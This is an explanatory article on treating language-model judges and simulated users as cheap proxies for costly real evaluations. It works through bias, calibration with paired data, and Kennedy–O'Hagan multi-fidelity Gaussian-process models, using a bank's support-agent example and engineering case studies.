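# Language-model simulators as cheap proxies for real evaluations: modelling the discrepancy and deciding when to trust the proxy

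## The costly measurement and its cheap stand-in

A language-model simulator is a large language model that researchers use to predict or imitate the result of a real evaluation. The real evaluation may be a laboratory experiment, an opinion survey, a trial with users or an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns customers to two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. These are slow and expensive, while a model's answer costs cents. The model's output, written f_L, is a proxy for the real measurement, written f_R, which is the result the decision is about. Statisticians have methods for combining many cheap results with a few costly ones, and researchers now apply these methods to language models.

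A bank's engineers might write forty versions of a customer-support agent, a chatbot that can look up accounts and take actions, and want to find the one that resolves the most customers' problems. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $10,000 on 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, in maths tutoring and document writing. A conversation with a person cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task, and one with a simulated person cost between 2 and 17 cents. At $6 and 10 cents per conversation, 200 conversations with each of the forty versions would cost the bank $48,000 with people and $800 with a simulator. In a trial on live customers, a bad version would also give real people wrong answers about their money.

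*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, uses for customers who ask where their new card is. Language models graded the agent's conversations, and the team dropped unpromising versions and released ten others, each to 1% of traffic at first. Versions with fewer failures in the grading later satisfied customers more, and the best scored 37 percentage points higher than the first version on a satisfaction measure. That is encouraging, but the team never tried the dropped versions with customers, so nobody knows whether some of them would have done well.

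### Four jobs for a language model

The simplest job for a simulator is to predict a number. An engineer describes a version of the agent and asks the simulator what share of problems the agent will resolve. *LABO* (2026), a method for choosing experiments, uses a language model this way to predict the results of flow-battery experiments. The predictions correlated with the real results at R = 0.81.

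The model can also serve as an LLM judge, reading a finished conversation and marking whether the agent solved the problem. Or it can answer as a survey respondent. The bank describes its customers to the model, asks whether they would let a chatbot reissue a card, and gets back an estimated percentage for each answer. Finally, the model can act as a user, typing to the agent turn by turn as a customer would.

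Developers often chain two of these jobs. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examines a routine in which simulated customers talk to each candidate agent, an LLM judge scores the transcripts, and the developer promotes the agent with the higher score. Errors can enter at both steps. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that its simulated customers were more cooperative than people, and that the model it studied most closely as a grader rated the feel of a conversation more favourably than the people who had taken part in it.

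### Noise, bias and paired data

Suppose one of the bank's versions in truth resolves 60% of problems, and an LLM judge reads its transcripts. Where the agent succeeded, the judge marks a success 90% of the time. Where the agent failed, the judge still marks a success 30% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that mistakes of these two sorts bias the raw average score. Here the average comes out, in expectation, at

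0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66.

With 10,000 transcripts, the usual 95% interval around that average runs from 65.1% to 66.9%. The average is wrong by six points despite this narrow interval, and another 10,000 transcripts would only tighten the interval around 66%.

The width of the interval comes from noise, random error that shrinks as more scores are averaged. The six points are bias, systematic error that remains however many scores the team collects. For an average of n scores with bias b and variance v per score, the expected squared error is b² + v/n. With 10,000 judged transcripts, b² is 0.0036 and v/n is about 0.00002. Human graders without bias would reach the same expected squared error after about 66 conversations. They would need about 67 to match a million judged transcripts.

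Combining several models improves the estimate little if they share the same errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of unit for simulated surveys, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. Across 961 older survey questions, the best of sixteen models was worth about 23 people, and an optimally weighted combination of all sixteen was worth 25. The combination would have been worth 207 people if the models' errors had been unrelated.

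The team needs paired data to find the six-point error, because the judge's scores alone can't reveal it. Paired data are cases with both the proxy's output and the real measurement. Suppose people regrade 100 of the transcripts and find 60 successes. The judge had passed 54 of those, and also 12 of the 40 failures. The team can now see both kinds of mistake and use these pairs to learn a correction from 66% to 60%, which is called calibration.

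The correction is itself noisy, because 12 out of 40 is a rough estimate with a standard error of about seven points. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the small human-labelled set to measure the judge's systematic error and the many judged examples to reduce variance.

Pairs also have to come from the setting where the stand-in will be used. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common shortcut in behavioural science, where researchers show that a model matches people in one study and then use it to replace people in a related one. They argue that this cannot rule out bias in the new setting. The bank would take the same risk if it checked its judge on questions about card delivery and then trusted it on overdue loans.

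### Predicting between measurements

Some of the forty versions differ only in a setting, such as the maximum length of a reply. If a limit of 100 words works well, a limit of 120 will probably work about as well. A Gaussian process expresses that expectation numerically, as a probability model over functions. The analyst starts with all the curves that might plausibly link the setting to the result, and each measurement shifts the weight towards curves that pass near it.

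For example, suppose that before any trial the team expects a 60% resolution rate at every length, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the results at 100 and 120 words, but only 0.1 between those at 100 and 300 words. A trial at 100 words then gives 70%, with a sample large enough to treat that figure as exact. The prediction at 120 words rises to 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 68%, and its standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points. At 300 words, the prediction rises only to 61%, and the standard deviation is still almost 10 points. The trial reduces uncertainty much more at nearby lengths than at distant ones, and the team can use this difference to decide where another trial would be most informative.

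If the assumptions hold, the 6 points mean that the true rate at 120 words lies between roughly 56% and 80% with 95% probability. If results change faster with length than the team assumed, this range is too narrow. The range also reflects uncertainty only about the quantity that was measured. A Gaussian process fitted to the judge's scores would estimate 66% with little uncertainty for the version that resolves 60%. Those scores contain no information about the gap between judge and customer, so the gap needs its own model.

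### Levels, ranks and changes

How good the proxy has to be depends on the decision. It has to be most accurate when it is used to estimate a level, as when the bank will launch only a version that resolves at least 70% of problems. Zhou and colleagues ran one agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks with real people and with simulated ones. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so it would have missed a 70% threshold with people but met it with the simulator that gave the highest rate.

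Ranking asks for less. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents on tasks where a largely automatic check establishes whether the agent did what the customer needed. That check plays the part of the real measurement. Separately, a language model rated how satisfied the customer would feel. Three of the agents, with satisfaction rescaled to run from 0 to 1, came out like this:

| Agent | Share of tasks completed | Satisfaction score from the language model |
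|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

As estimates of completion, all three scores are too high by 0.20 or more, but they rank the agents correctly because the error is nearly the same for all three. A team that picked the top scorer would have picked the best agent. However, a fourth agent, Qwen3-32B in its more random configuration, completed only 0.37 of its tasks and also scored 0.77, the same as Mistral-Large-3. A proxy ranks two options correctly when its errors on them differ by less than the options themselves do, so even a small difference in error can reverse the order of close competitors. The LLM judge in the same experiments was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions, which the satisfaction rater was not. It ordered the 25 agents with a rank correlation of 0.94, but among pairs whose completion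 rates differed by less than 0.1, it still ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time.

The third use is to decide whether a change helps. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) predicts that simulated users will be used in A/B tests of a new agent version against the existing one. In such a test, the bank wants to know the treatment effect, which is the difference the change makes compared with leaving the agent as it was. If a new version raises the resolution rate from 60% to 65%, the average from the judge that passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures rises from 66% to 69%, so a gain of five points looks like three. If another version resolves no more problems than before but words its replies more confidently, and the judge now passes 40% of failures, its average rises to 70%, which is higher than the average for the version that resolves more problems.

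A proxy can also exaggerate a change. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge and a human rater scored code before and after a language model tidied it. Both preferred the tidied code in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's ratings rose 2.8 times as much as the human's. With only one human rater, it is hard to know which of the two was wrong. Someone deciding whether the tidying was worth doing would need to know the size of the improvement as well as its direction.

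What happens after the decision also matters. Hullman and colleagues separate exploratory research, where simulations help choose what to test next, from confirmatory research, where the result has to support a claim about people. If the bank uses its proxy to cut forty versions to five and then tries the five on customers, keeping a bad version wastes one trial. Cutting a good version is harder to notice because the bank doesn't try it on customers.

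### From engineering simulation to language models

Multi-fidelity methods combine high-fidelity sources, which are accurate but need more resources, with low-fidelity sources, which are less accurate but need fewer. They developed in engineering, where a coarse simulation of the air flowing over a wing might take minutes and a fine one days. Engineers ran the coarse simulation many times and the fine one rarely, and learned how the two were related. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) traces the statistical method to Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, who in 2000 treated the high-fidelity result as a scaled copy of the low-fidelity one plus a discrepancy. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data* (2026) describes the aim in machine learning as a model that needs fewer resources to evaluate than the high-fidelity source and is more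 accurate than any of the low-fidelity ones.

A language model differs from the usual low-cost stand-in. A coarse airflow simulation rests on the same physics as the fine one, so an engineer who distrusts it can refine the grid and check whether the answer converges. A language model has no equations to refine. The nearest equivalent is switching to a more capable model, which helps in some cases but not others. Bang and colleagues found that larger and higher-tier models predict survey answers better, but Zhou and colleagues, with 31 simulators, found that more capable models do not reliably resemble real users more closely.

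The output is also random. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) asks a model how often readers will click on a headline and runs it at a temperature of 0.7, at which the same question can get different answers. Averaging repeated answers reduces that noise, but not the effect of the choice of model. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. A model's training data may also include the results of published studies, in which case its success at predicting them is a poor guide to how well it will predict new ones.

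### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory shows what a team can learn from paired data and how many pairs a correction needs, but not how large any actual model's errors are. In optimisation experiments, an algorithm chooses between asking the language model and running the real experiment. These experiments show whether the proxy reduces the number of real measurements needed to find a good design. It may do so even when its predicted levels are inaccurate, because real experiments check the promising candidates. Survey comparisons test levels directly against people's answers. Comparisons of simulated and real users provide evidence about both levels and the ranking of agents, in conversations where one odd reply can alter everything after it. The most direct evidence on whether a change helps comes from collections of randomised experiments, which let researchers compare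 predicted and observed effects across many different changes.

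## The Kennedy–O'Hagan model: predicting a costly result from a cheap one

The bank can get proxy scores for all forty versions of its agent, but it can run real trials for only a few. It needs to predict the real results for the others and have some idea of how far to trust those predictions. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, solved this problem for computer simulations that scientists can run at different levels of sophistication. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. *Bayesian Hierarchical Emulators for Multi-Level Models* (2025) describes the approach as widely adopted.

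In the notation for proxies, the model is

f_R(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ(x).

Here x is a case, such as one version of the agent described by its settings. The scale factor ρ (rho) is a number that stretches or shrinks the differences between proxy results. The discrepancy δ(x) (delta) is whatever remains, which may vary from case to case. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated f_L and δ as independent Gaussian processes, so the analyst has one probability model for the proxy's curve and another for the discrepancy.

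The bank's LLM judge, which passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, fits this form exactly. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.6 f_R, which rearranges to f_R = 1.67 f_L − 0.5. The scale factor is 1.67, and the discrepancy is −0.5 for every version except the one with more confident wording. Two exact pairs from the other versions would be enough to find both numbers. The judge scores the confident version 0.70 when its true rate is 0.60, so its discrepancy is −0.57. A team that assumed a constant −0.5 would predict a true rate of 0.67 for it.

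### The assumption behind the formula

The formula follows from an assumption about information. Once the analyst knows the cheap result at x, cheap results at other points say nothing more about the costly result at x. Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, writes this as a conditional covariance of zero:

Cov( f_R(x), f_L(x′) given f_L(x) ) = 0 for every x′ other than x.

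Statisticians call it a Markov property. To get from there to the formula, let k_L(x, x′) stand for the covariance between the proxy's results at x and x′. For jointly Gaussian quantities, the condition is the same as

Cov( f_R(x), f_L(x′) ) = [ Cov( f_R(x), f_L(x) ) / k_L(x, x) ] × k_L(x, x′).

The ratio in square brackets is ρ, the slope of a regression of the real result on the proxy's result at the same point. Subtracting ρ f_L(x) from f_R(x) leaves a remainder, δ(x), that has zero covariance with the proxy at every point, which for Gaussian quantities means the two are independent. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the slope constant, although it could change with x. O'Hagan (1998), in *A Markov property for covariance structures*, had already proved a general result of this kind, in which a Markov-like assumption implies that a covariance is a product of simpler ones, apart from an arbitrary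 scaling.

The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose simulated customers tolerate longer replies than real customers do, so that real satisfaction at 100 words follows simulated satisfaction at 150. The proxy's result at 150 words then helps predict real satisfaction at 100 words, even when its result at 100 is already known. The model has no term for a shift in reply length, so the effect of the shift becomes part of δ, and the bank has to use real measurements to learn a shape that was already in the proxy's results.

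When the proxy's output is random, the assumption concerns its long-run average at x, not a single score. If the score at 100 words comes from only 20 simulated conversations, the scores at 90 and 110 words still help to estimate the average at 100.

### From the formula to a prediction

To predict, the analyst needs the covariance between any two results, cheap or costly. Write k_δ(x, x′) for the covariance of the discrepancy at two points. Substituting ρ f_L + δ for f_R gives three cases:

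| Pair of results | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Proxy at x and proxy at x′ | k_L(x, x′) |
| Real at x and proxy at x′ | ρ k_L(x, x′) |
| Real at x and real at x′ | ρ² k_L(x, x′) + k_δ(x, x′) |

The second row has no discrepancy term because the discrepancy is independent of the proxy. In the third row, each real result contributes a factor of ρ and its own discrepancy, and the cross terms between proxy and discrepancy are zero.

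Put all the results so far, cheap and costly, into one list z, and let V be the matrix of their covariances. Let t(x) be the list of covariances between the unknown f_R(x) and each result in z. The prediction at x is then Gaussian, with

mean = μ_R(x) + t(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ)

variance = ρ² k_L(x, x) + k_δ(x, x) − t(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ t(x),

where μ_R(x) and μ are the values the analyst expected before seeing any data. These equations do for many results at once what the step from 100 to 120 words did for one. Each surprise in the data moves the prediction in proportion to its covariance with the target, and each result reduces the variance or leaves it unchanged.

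The matrix hides how the two sources divide the work. Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, proved that the same prediction splits into two smaller ones when every case with a real measurement also has a proxy result. The analyst predicts the proxy at x from the cheap data alone, multiplies by ρ, and adds a prediction of the discrepancy. With s² for the variance of each prediction,

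s_R²(x) = ρ² s_L²(x) + s_δ²(x)

s_δ²(x) = k_δ(x, x) − k_δ(x, D) K_δ⁻¹ k_δ(D, x).

D is the set of cases with real measurements, and K_δ is the covariance matrix of the discrepancy at those cases. The second line contains no proxy results, so more proxy runs can reduce s_L² to zero but will not change s_δ². Only a real measurement, at x or at a case whose discrepancy is correlated with the one at x, reduces s_δ².

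The equations also imply a limit on how much a proxy alone can reduce uncertainty about the real result. Far from any real measurement, knowing the proxy's result exactly reduces the variance of the real result from ρ² k_L + k_δ to k_δ. The share of variance removed is ρ² k_L / (ρ² k_L + k_δ), which is the square of the correlation R between the two sources. A correlation of 0.81, as in LABO's battery experiments, removes 66% of the variance but leaves the standard deviation at 59% of its original value.

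### Four versions of the agent

Suppose the bank has tried four versions on so many customers that it can treat the real scores as exact. It can then fit a least-squares line to predict the real score from the proxy score. The slope is ρ, and the intercept is the average level of the discrepancy.

| Proxy score | Real score | Prediction from the line | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.401 | −0.001 |
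| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.467 | −0.007 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.533 | +0.017 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.599 | −0.009 |

The mean proxy score is 0.65 and the mean real score is 0.50. The products of each proxy score's distance from its mean and the matching real score's distance from its mean add up to 0.033, and the squared proxy distances add up to 0.05. So ρ = 0.033 / 0.05 = 0.66, and the intercept is 0.50 − 0.66 × 0.65 = 0.071. A ten-point gap between two proxy scores therefore corresponds to a real gap of about 6.6 points.

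A fifth version with a proxy score of 0.75 has a predicted real score of 0.071 + 0.66 × 0.75 = 0.566, about 18 points below its proxy score. If the fifth version closely resembles the third, the bank can improve this prediction slightly by using the third version's remainder of +0.017. With a correlation of 0.8 between their discrepancies, and taking the line as known, the prediction rises by 0.8 × 0.017, to about 0.58. In what follows, the fifth version resembles none of the others, so the bank predicts its real score from the line alone.

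Let the proxy score of 0.75 have a standard deviation of 0.02, about what 470 simulated conversations would give, and let the discrepancy have one of 0.015, close to the spread of the remainders in the table. The variance of the prediction is

0.66² × 0.02² + 0.015² = 0.000174 + 0.000225 = 0.000399,

and the standard deviation is about 0.020. The discrepancy supplies 56% of the variance. Unlimited simulated conversations would lower the standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.015, which may be worth having at ten cents each. With a standard deviation of 0.05 for the discrepancy, the total is 0.052 and the discrepancy supplies about 93% of the variance. Unlimited conversations would then take the figure from 0.052 to 0.050, so the bank would do better to spend the money on customers.

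The calculations so far treat ρ and the intercept as known, but four pairs don't determine them well. The standard error of ρ is 0.065, and with two degrees of freedom its 95% interval is 0.38 to 0.94. For a version whose proxy score is exactly 0.75, treating the line as known gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.60. The usual regression interval, which allows for errors in the line and in the estimated spread, is 0.49 to 0.64. Le Gratiet warns that non-Bayesian fitting may understate the variance, and offers a Bayesian version that averages over plausible values of ρ, the intercept and the variances. He also estimates ρ and the intercept together, because a steeper line with a lower intercept can fit the pairs about equally well.

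### Where to take the costly measurements

Analysts usually run the real evaluation only at inputs where they also run the proxy, which is called nesting. Forrester, in *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, explains that the ratio and the difference between the two sources come from these paired results, which he calls collocated data. With a pair at input x, the analyst can observe the discrepancy directly by subtracting ρ f_L(x) from f_R(x). Without the proxy's result at x, the analyst has to predict it first, and any error in that prediction mixes with the discrepancy. Le Gratiet points out that the model works without nesting, but nesting lets the analyst estimate the proxy's parameters and the discrepancy's separately, using simple formulas.

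Nesting costs the bank very little. Two hundred simulated conversations cost $20, so the bank has no reason to try a version on customers without also running it through the simulator.

The choice of versions matters more. The bank should include some that it expects to do badly. If it tested only its four highest scorers, and their proxy scores were 0.77, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, ten times closer together than those in the example, the standard error of ρ would be ten times larger, about 0.65, and the bank would learn almost nothing about the slope. Engineers spread their points for a similar reason. Forrester, Sóbester and Keane, in *Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling*, use an exchange algorithm to choose which points to sample at each level. Le Gratiet works in the opposite order, spreading the few high-fidelity points evenly and then placing the low-fidelity points around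 them.

The gain comes from cases that have a proxy result but no real one. Le Gratiet drew 500 random designs, each with 25 cheap runs and between 5 and 25 costly runs. With few costly runs, the two-source model was clearly more accurate than a Gaussian process fitted to the costly runs alone, but the two models' errors converged as the number of costly runs approached 25. He attributes this convergence to the Markov property, although the proxy's results cancel exactly only if the proxy and the discrepancy also have the same correlation function.

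Because the variance splits by source, an analyst can also use it to decide what to run next. Ghosh, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A Strategy for Adaptive Sampling of Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process*, look for the run that reduces uncertainty most per unit of cost. They compare this with a simpler rule, which finds the point with the largest total uncertainty, divides each source's standard deviation by its cost, and runs the source with the larger ratio. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* (2012) also accounts for how far a measurement's influence extends. If the discrepancy changes slowly from case to case, one costly run corrects the predictions for many nearby cases, so costly runs get more of the budget.

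These rules suit simulators that give nearly the same output every time, so one run is enough to determine the value at a point, whereas one simulated conversation gives very little information. If real conversations cost sixty times as much as simulated ones, a bank following the simpler rule would keep buying simulated ones until the proxy's standard deviation was a sixtieth of the discrepancy's, long after they had stopped noticeably improving the prediction. The bank should instead compare how much variance another batch of each kind would remove.

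### Results in engineering

Le Gratiet tested the model on a simulator of turbulent gas mixtures with two input parameters. The program took 8 minutes on a fine mesh and 15 seconds on a coarse one. A Gaussian process fitted to five fine runs predicted 175 further fine runs with a typical error of 0.133. Adding 25 coarse runs cut the error to 0.038. The model estimated its error at 0.046, or 0.058 after allowing for uncertainty in the line, so it didn't understate the error. This is a favourable case, since the fine and coarse runs solve the same equations and the estimated ρ was 0.92.

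The same experiment shows that a check on the paired data can easily mislead. Le Gratiet left out one fine run at a time and predicted it from the rest. The error was 0.005 when he kept the coarse result at that point and 0.10 when he removed it too. The smaller figure applies only to points where the analyst has a coarse result. The bank can run its simulator on any version, so it needs the check that keeps the coarse result, though five points give a rough answer with either check.

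Forrester used a much cruder proxy, a two-dimensional flow program that takes a few seconds to run. He combined 120 runs of it with 12 wind tunnel tests of a small unmanned aircraft's wing, whose shape depends on six parameters. The two sets of results showed starkly different trends, but combining them still reduced the cross-validation error by a modest 21% compared with using the wind tunnel data alone.

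His second example, the rear wing of a racing car, is closer to the bank's task because it is a search for a better design. Simulating the full car took 12 to 15 hours, and simulating the wing alone took about an hour and a half. Starting from 10 full-car and 120 wing-only simulations, Forrester used the model to choose five more designs to simulate in full, and found a significantly better wing. But the gap between the two simulations widened as the search went on, and the design that performed best in the full-car simulation was not the best in the wing-only one. A search moves away from the ordinary designs on which the analyst first measured the discrepancy. The new full-car simulations kept the correction up to date.

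These cases share a condition that Giannoukou, Marelli and Sudret (2024) state in *Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data*. For the combined model to beat one built from high-fidelity data alone, the discrepancy has to be simpler than the high-fidelity function itself. The wing-only simulation was wrong about the full car, but its error changed smoothly with the design, so a few full runs were enough to estimate the correction. If a language model's errors vary as much from version to version as the real results do, the bank has to learn something just as complicated as before from the same few trials.

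### Extensions, and the failures they repair

A bank may have more than two sources of results, such as a small language model, a large one, paid testers and customers. Kennedy and O'Hagan's model handles this by treating each level as a scaled copy of the one below plus its own discrepancy. The original form puts all the results into one covariance matrix. The work of inverting this matrix grows with the cube of its size, and large matrices of this kind are prone to numerical errors. Le Gratiet's recursive version fits the levels one after another. With three levels of 1,000 results each, it replaces a matrix of 3,000 rows with three of 1,000, which takes about a ninth of the work. He also lets the scale factor ρ vary with x, for proxies that exaggerate differences in one region and understate them in another.

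A varying ρ still assumes that at any given x the real result is a straight-line function of the proxy's. An LLM judge that gives every competent version about 0.9 doesn't fit this assumption, because a small difference near the top of its scale may correspond to a large real difference. The nonlinear autoregressive Gaussian process, or NARGP, replaces the linear formula with a general function of both x and f_L(x), which the analyst learns from the pairs. Learning a more general function takes more data. Giannoukou and colleagues cite a comparison in which non-linear methods could outperform linear ones when the sources were weakly correlated, but needed more of the costly data.

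With several levels, both methods pass information up a chain, and each level uses only the one directly below it. *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data*, the work of Rex, Qian and Peterson in 2026, removes the chain. The analyst fits a model to the lowest level, gives its predictions as an extra input to the next, and continues upwards, so that the final Gaussian process has the predictions of every lower level among its inputs. The lower models can be any regression method, which helps when the cheap data run to tens of thousands of points. The three researchers compared typical errors on three problems:

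| Method | Synthetic function | Flame speed at 850 K | Supersonic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly data only | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.131 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| NARGP | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| All lower levels as inputs | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

The synthetic problem was designed to make the linear chain fail. The target function is a sine wave multiplied by a decaying exponential. One proxy gives the sine wave and the other gives the exponential, but a linear chain can't multiply them. Kennedy and O'Hagan's model did worse on this problem than a Gaussian process that didn't use the proxies. Adding a proxy may therefore not help, even after a correction.

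On the two engineering problems, Kennedy and O'Hagan's model cut the error to about a fifth of what the costly data alone gave. The flame problem required extrapolation, with 16 costly results at 450 and 550 K and a test at 850 K. The new method was much more accurate there, but it included a linear trend while the others started from a constant, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the chain. On the flow problem, the new method was only slightly more accurate than Kennedy and O'Hagan's model, and its 99% intervals contained the true velocity only 92.4% of the time.

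Some sources can't be ranked by accuracy. In *Conglomerate Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Process Modeling, with Application to Heavy-Ion Collisions*, Ji, Yuchi and colleagues (2023) study a simulation of colliding nuclei that runs in three stages, each with its own precision settings. A run with a precise first stage and a coarse second is neither better nor worse overall than the reverse. Their model, CONFIG, takes the precision settings as inputs and predicts what the result would be if every stage were perfectly precise. The bank has a similar problem when it pairs a strong simulated customer with a weak judge, or a weak customer with a strong judge. It can't use CONFIG directly, because CONFIG relies on the error shrinking to zero as the settings become finer, and a language model has no setting that converges on real customers.

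The last repair is to account for noise in the real data. The basic model treats each costly result as exact, which is reasonable for a deterministic program but wrong for people. If each real score in the four-version example came from 200 customers, its standard deviation would be about 0.035, more than twice the discrepancy's 0.015. A model without a noise term would fit every score exactly, so its estimate of the discrepancy would include sampling noise. Giannoukou and colleagues add a noise term at both levels and treat physical experiments as the costly source.

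Analysts often confuse a confidence interval, which covers the true underlying value, with a prediction interval, which covers the next noisy measurement of it. For the fifth version, with a standard deviation of 0.020, the confidence interval runs from 53% to 61%. The prediction interval for a new trial with 200 customers runs from about 49% to 65%, so a trial result of 50% would not prove that the model had failed. Engineers have more often used physical experiments to tune a simulator's own parameters, which is the subject of Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper on calibration. In that setting, a wrongly tuned parameter can be hard to distinguish from a discrepancy.

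## Why the discrepancy is hard to separate from the proxy

Suppose the bank's simulator has a setting for the share of customers who are impatient. The agent resolves 80% of problems for patient simulated customers and 50% for impatient ones. In a trial, it resolves 62% of real customers' problems. The bank can reproduce that figure by setting the impatient share to 60%, because 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62. It can also set the share to 40%, which gives 68%, and attribute the six-point gap to a discrepancy, perhaps because simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. The two explanations fit the trial equally well, but they imply different gains from improving the agent. Raising its success rate with impatient customers from 50% to 60% would add six points overall if 60% of customers are impatient and four points if 40% are.

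Simulators with unknown settings are the subject of Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). Scientists usually adjusted such settings until the simulator matched their observations, and then made predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the uncertainty about the settings and added a discrepancy for the error that remains even at the best-fitting values. One of their examples used data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Siberia. Hankin (2005), in *Introducing BACCO, an R Bundle for Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Output*, writes their model in a form equivalent to

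f_R(x) = ρ f_L(x, θ) + δ(x),

with random error added to each observation of f_R. Here θ (theta) stands for the settings, such as the impatient share. In the 2000 model, the proxy had one result for each case x. Now it has a different result for every θ, and the analyst has to learn θ, ρ and δ from the same real measurements.

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, argues that the measurements can't determine θ. For any θ, setting δ(x) = f_R(x) − ρ f_L(x, θ) makes ρ f_L(x, θ) + δ(x) equal the real result at every x. Unlimited measurements would determine f_R exactly within their range, but every θ would still fit them perfectly. In statistical terms, θ is not identifiable, or θ and δ are confounded. A Bayesian analysis still produces an estimate of θ, but the estimate depends on which discrepancies the analyst considered plausible beforehand. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian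 Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that this dependence remains even when the number of observations becomes very large.

Wrong settings can even fit better than the right ones. In Plumlee's example, a ball starts 8 metres up, moving downwards at 1 metre per second, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared. The simulator leaves out air resistance, which slows the real ball. With the correct speed and gravity, it puts the ball at 2.0 metres after one second, but the real height is 3.5 metres. The simulator gives 3.5 metres if the starting speed is set to 1.5 and gravity to 6, which are both wrong.

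### The simple machine

*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) studies the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulator ignores friction and computes work as θ times effort, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction lowers the real output at effort x to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work, while the simulator gives 2.60 even with the correct efficiency.

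An analyst who leaves out the discrepancy would fit a straight line through zero. O'Hagan reports the resulting estimates of efficiency, with their standard deviations in brackets:

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
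| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

When efforts range from 0.1 to 4, the estimate from 11 measurements is three standard deviations below the true value. The estimate from 91 is more than six below, because the extra measurements reduce the standard deviation but not the bias. The line fitted to those 91 measurements also gives wrong predictions, with 0.86 at an effort of 1.5, where the machine delivers 0.91, and 3.43 at an effort of 6, where the machine delivers 3.00.

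O'Hagan's second example is an object that warms in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted an imperfect simulator to 91 temperatures from the early heating phase. The fitted simulator predicted a peak of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the real peak was 12.2 at time 2.2.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan next added a discrepancy term to the simple machine model and gave it a vague prior, a Gaussian process centred on zero. The range of plausible efficiencies became much wider, and extra data no longer made the analyst more certain of a wrong value. But the range still excluded the true efficiency, 0.65. With that efficiency, the discrepancy is negative at every positive effort and reaches −0.43 at an effort of 4, whereas with an efficiency of 0.57 it stays between −0.11 and +0.05. A prior centred on zero favours the smaller discrepancy and therefore the wrong efficiency.

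Within the range of the measurements, at an effort of 1.5, the simulator plus its discrepancy predicted the work correctly, and more measurements improved the prediction. The measurements stopped at an effort of 4, and adding more didn't improve the prediction at 6. That prediction was still acceptable, with a wide interval, but predictions at higher efforts were worse. Far from the measured efforts, the data give no information about the discrepancy, so the prediction depends on the simulator with its wrong efficiency.

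Finally, they added to the model what an engineer would know about friction. The discrepancy is zero at zero effort, its slope there is also zero, and it is decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The analysis recovered the true efficiency only with realistic information of this kind. The constraints work because they make the simulator exact for very small efforts, so the initial slope of the data must equal the efficiency. To extrapolate, the analyst must also know how friction behaves at efforts that nobody has measured.

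Modelling the discrepancy sometimes widens the interval enough to include the true value, as it did when *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) estimated gravity with an imperfect simulator. The calibrated simulator in that example predicted the data accurately with the discrepancy term but less accurately without it, so using the fitted settings alone can be risky.

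### The cost of separating them

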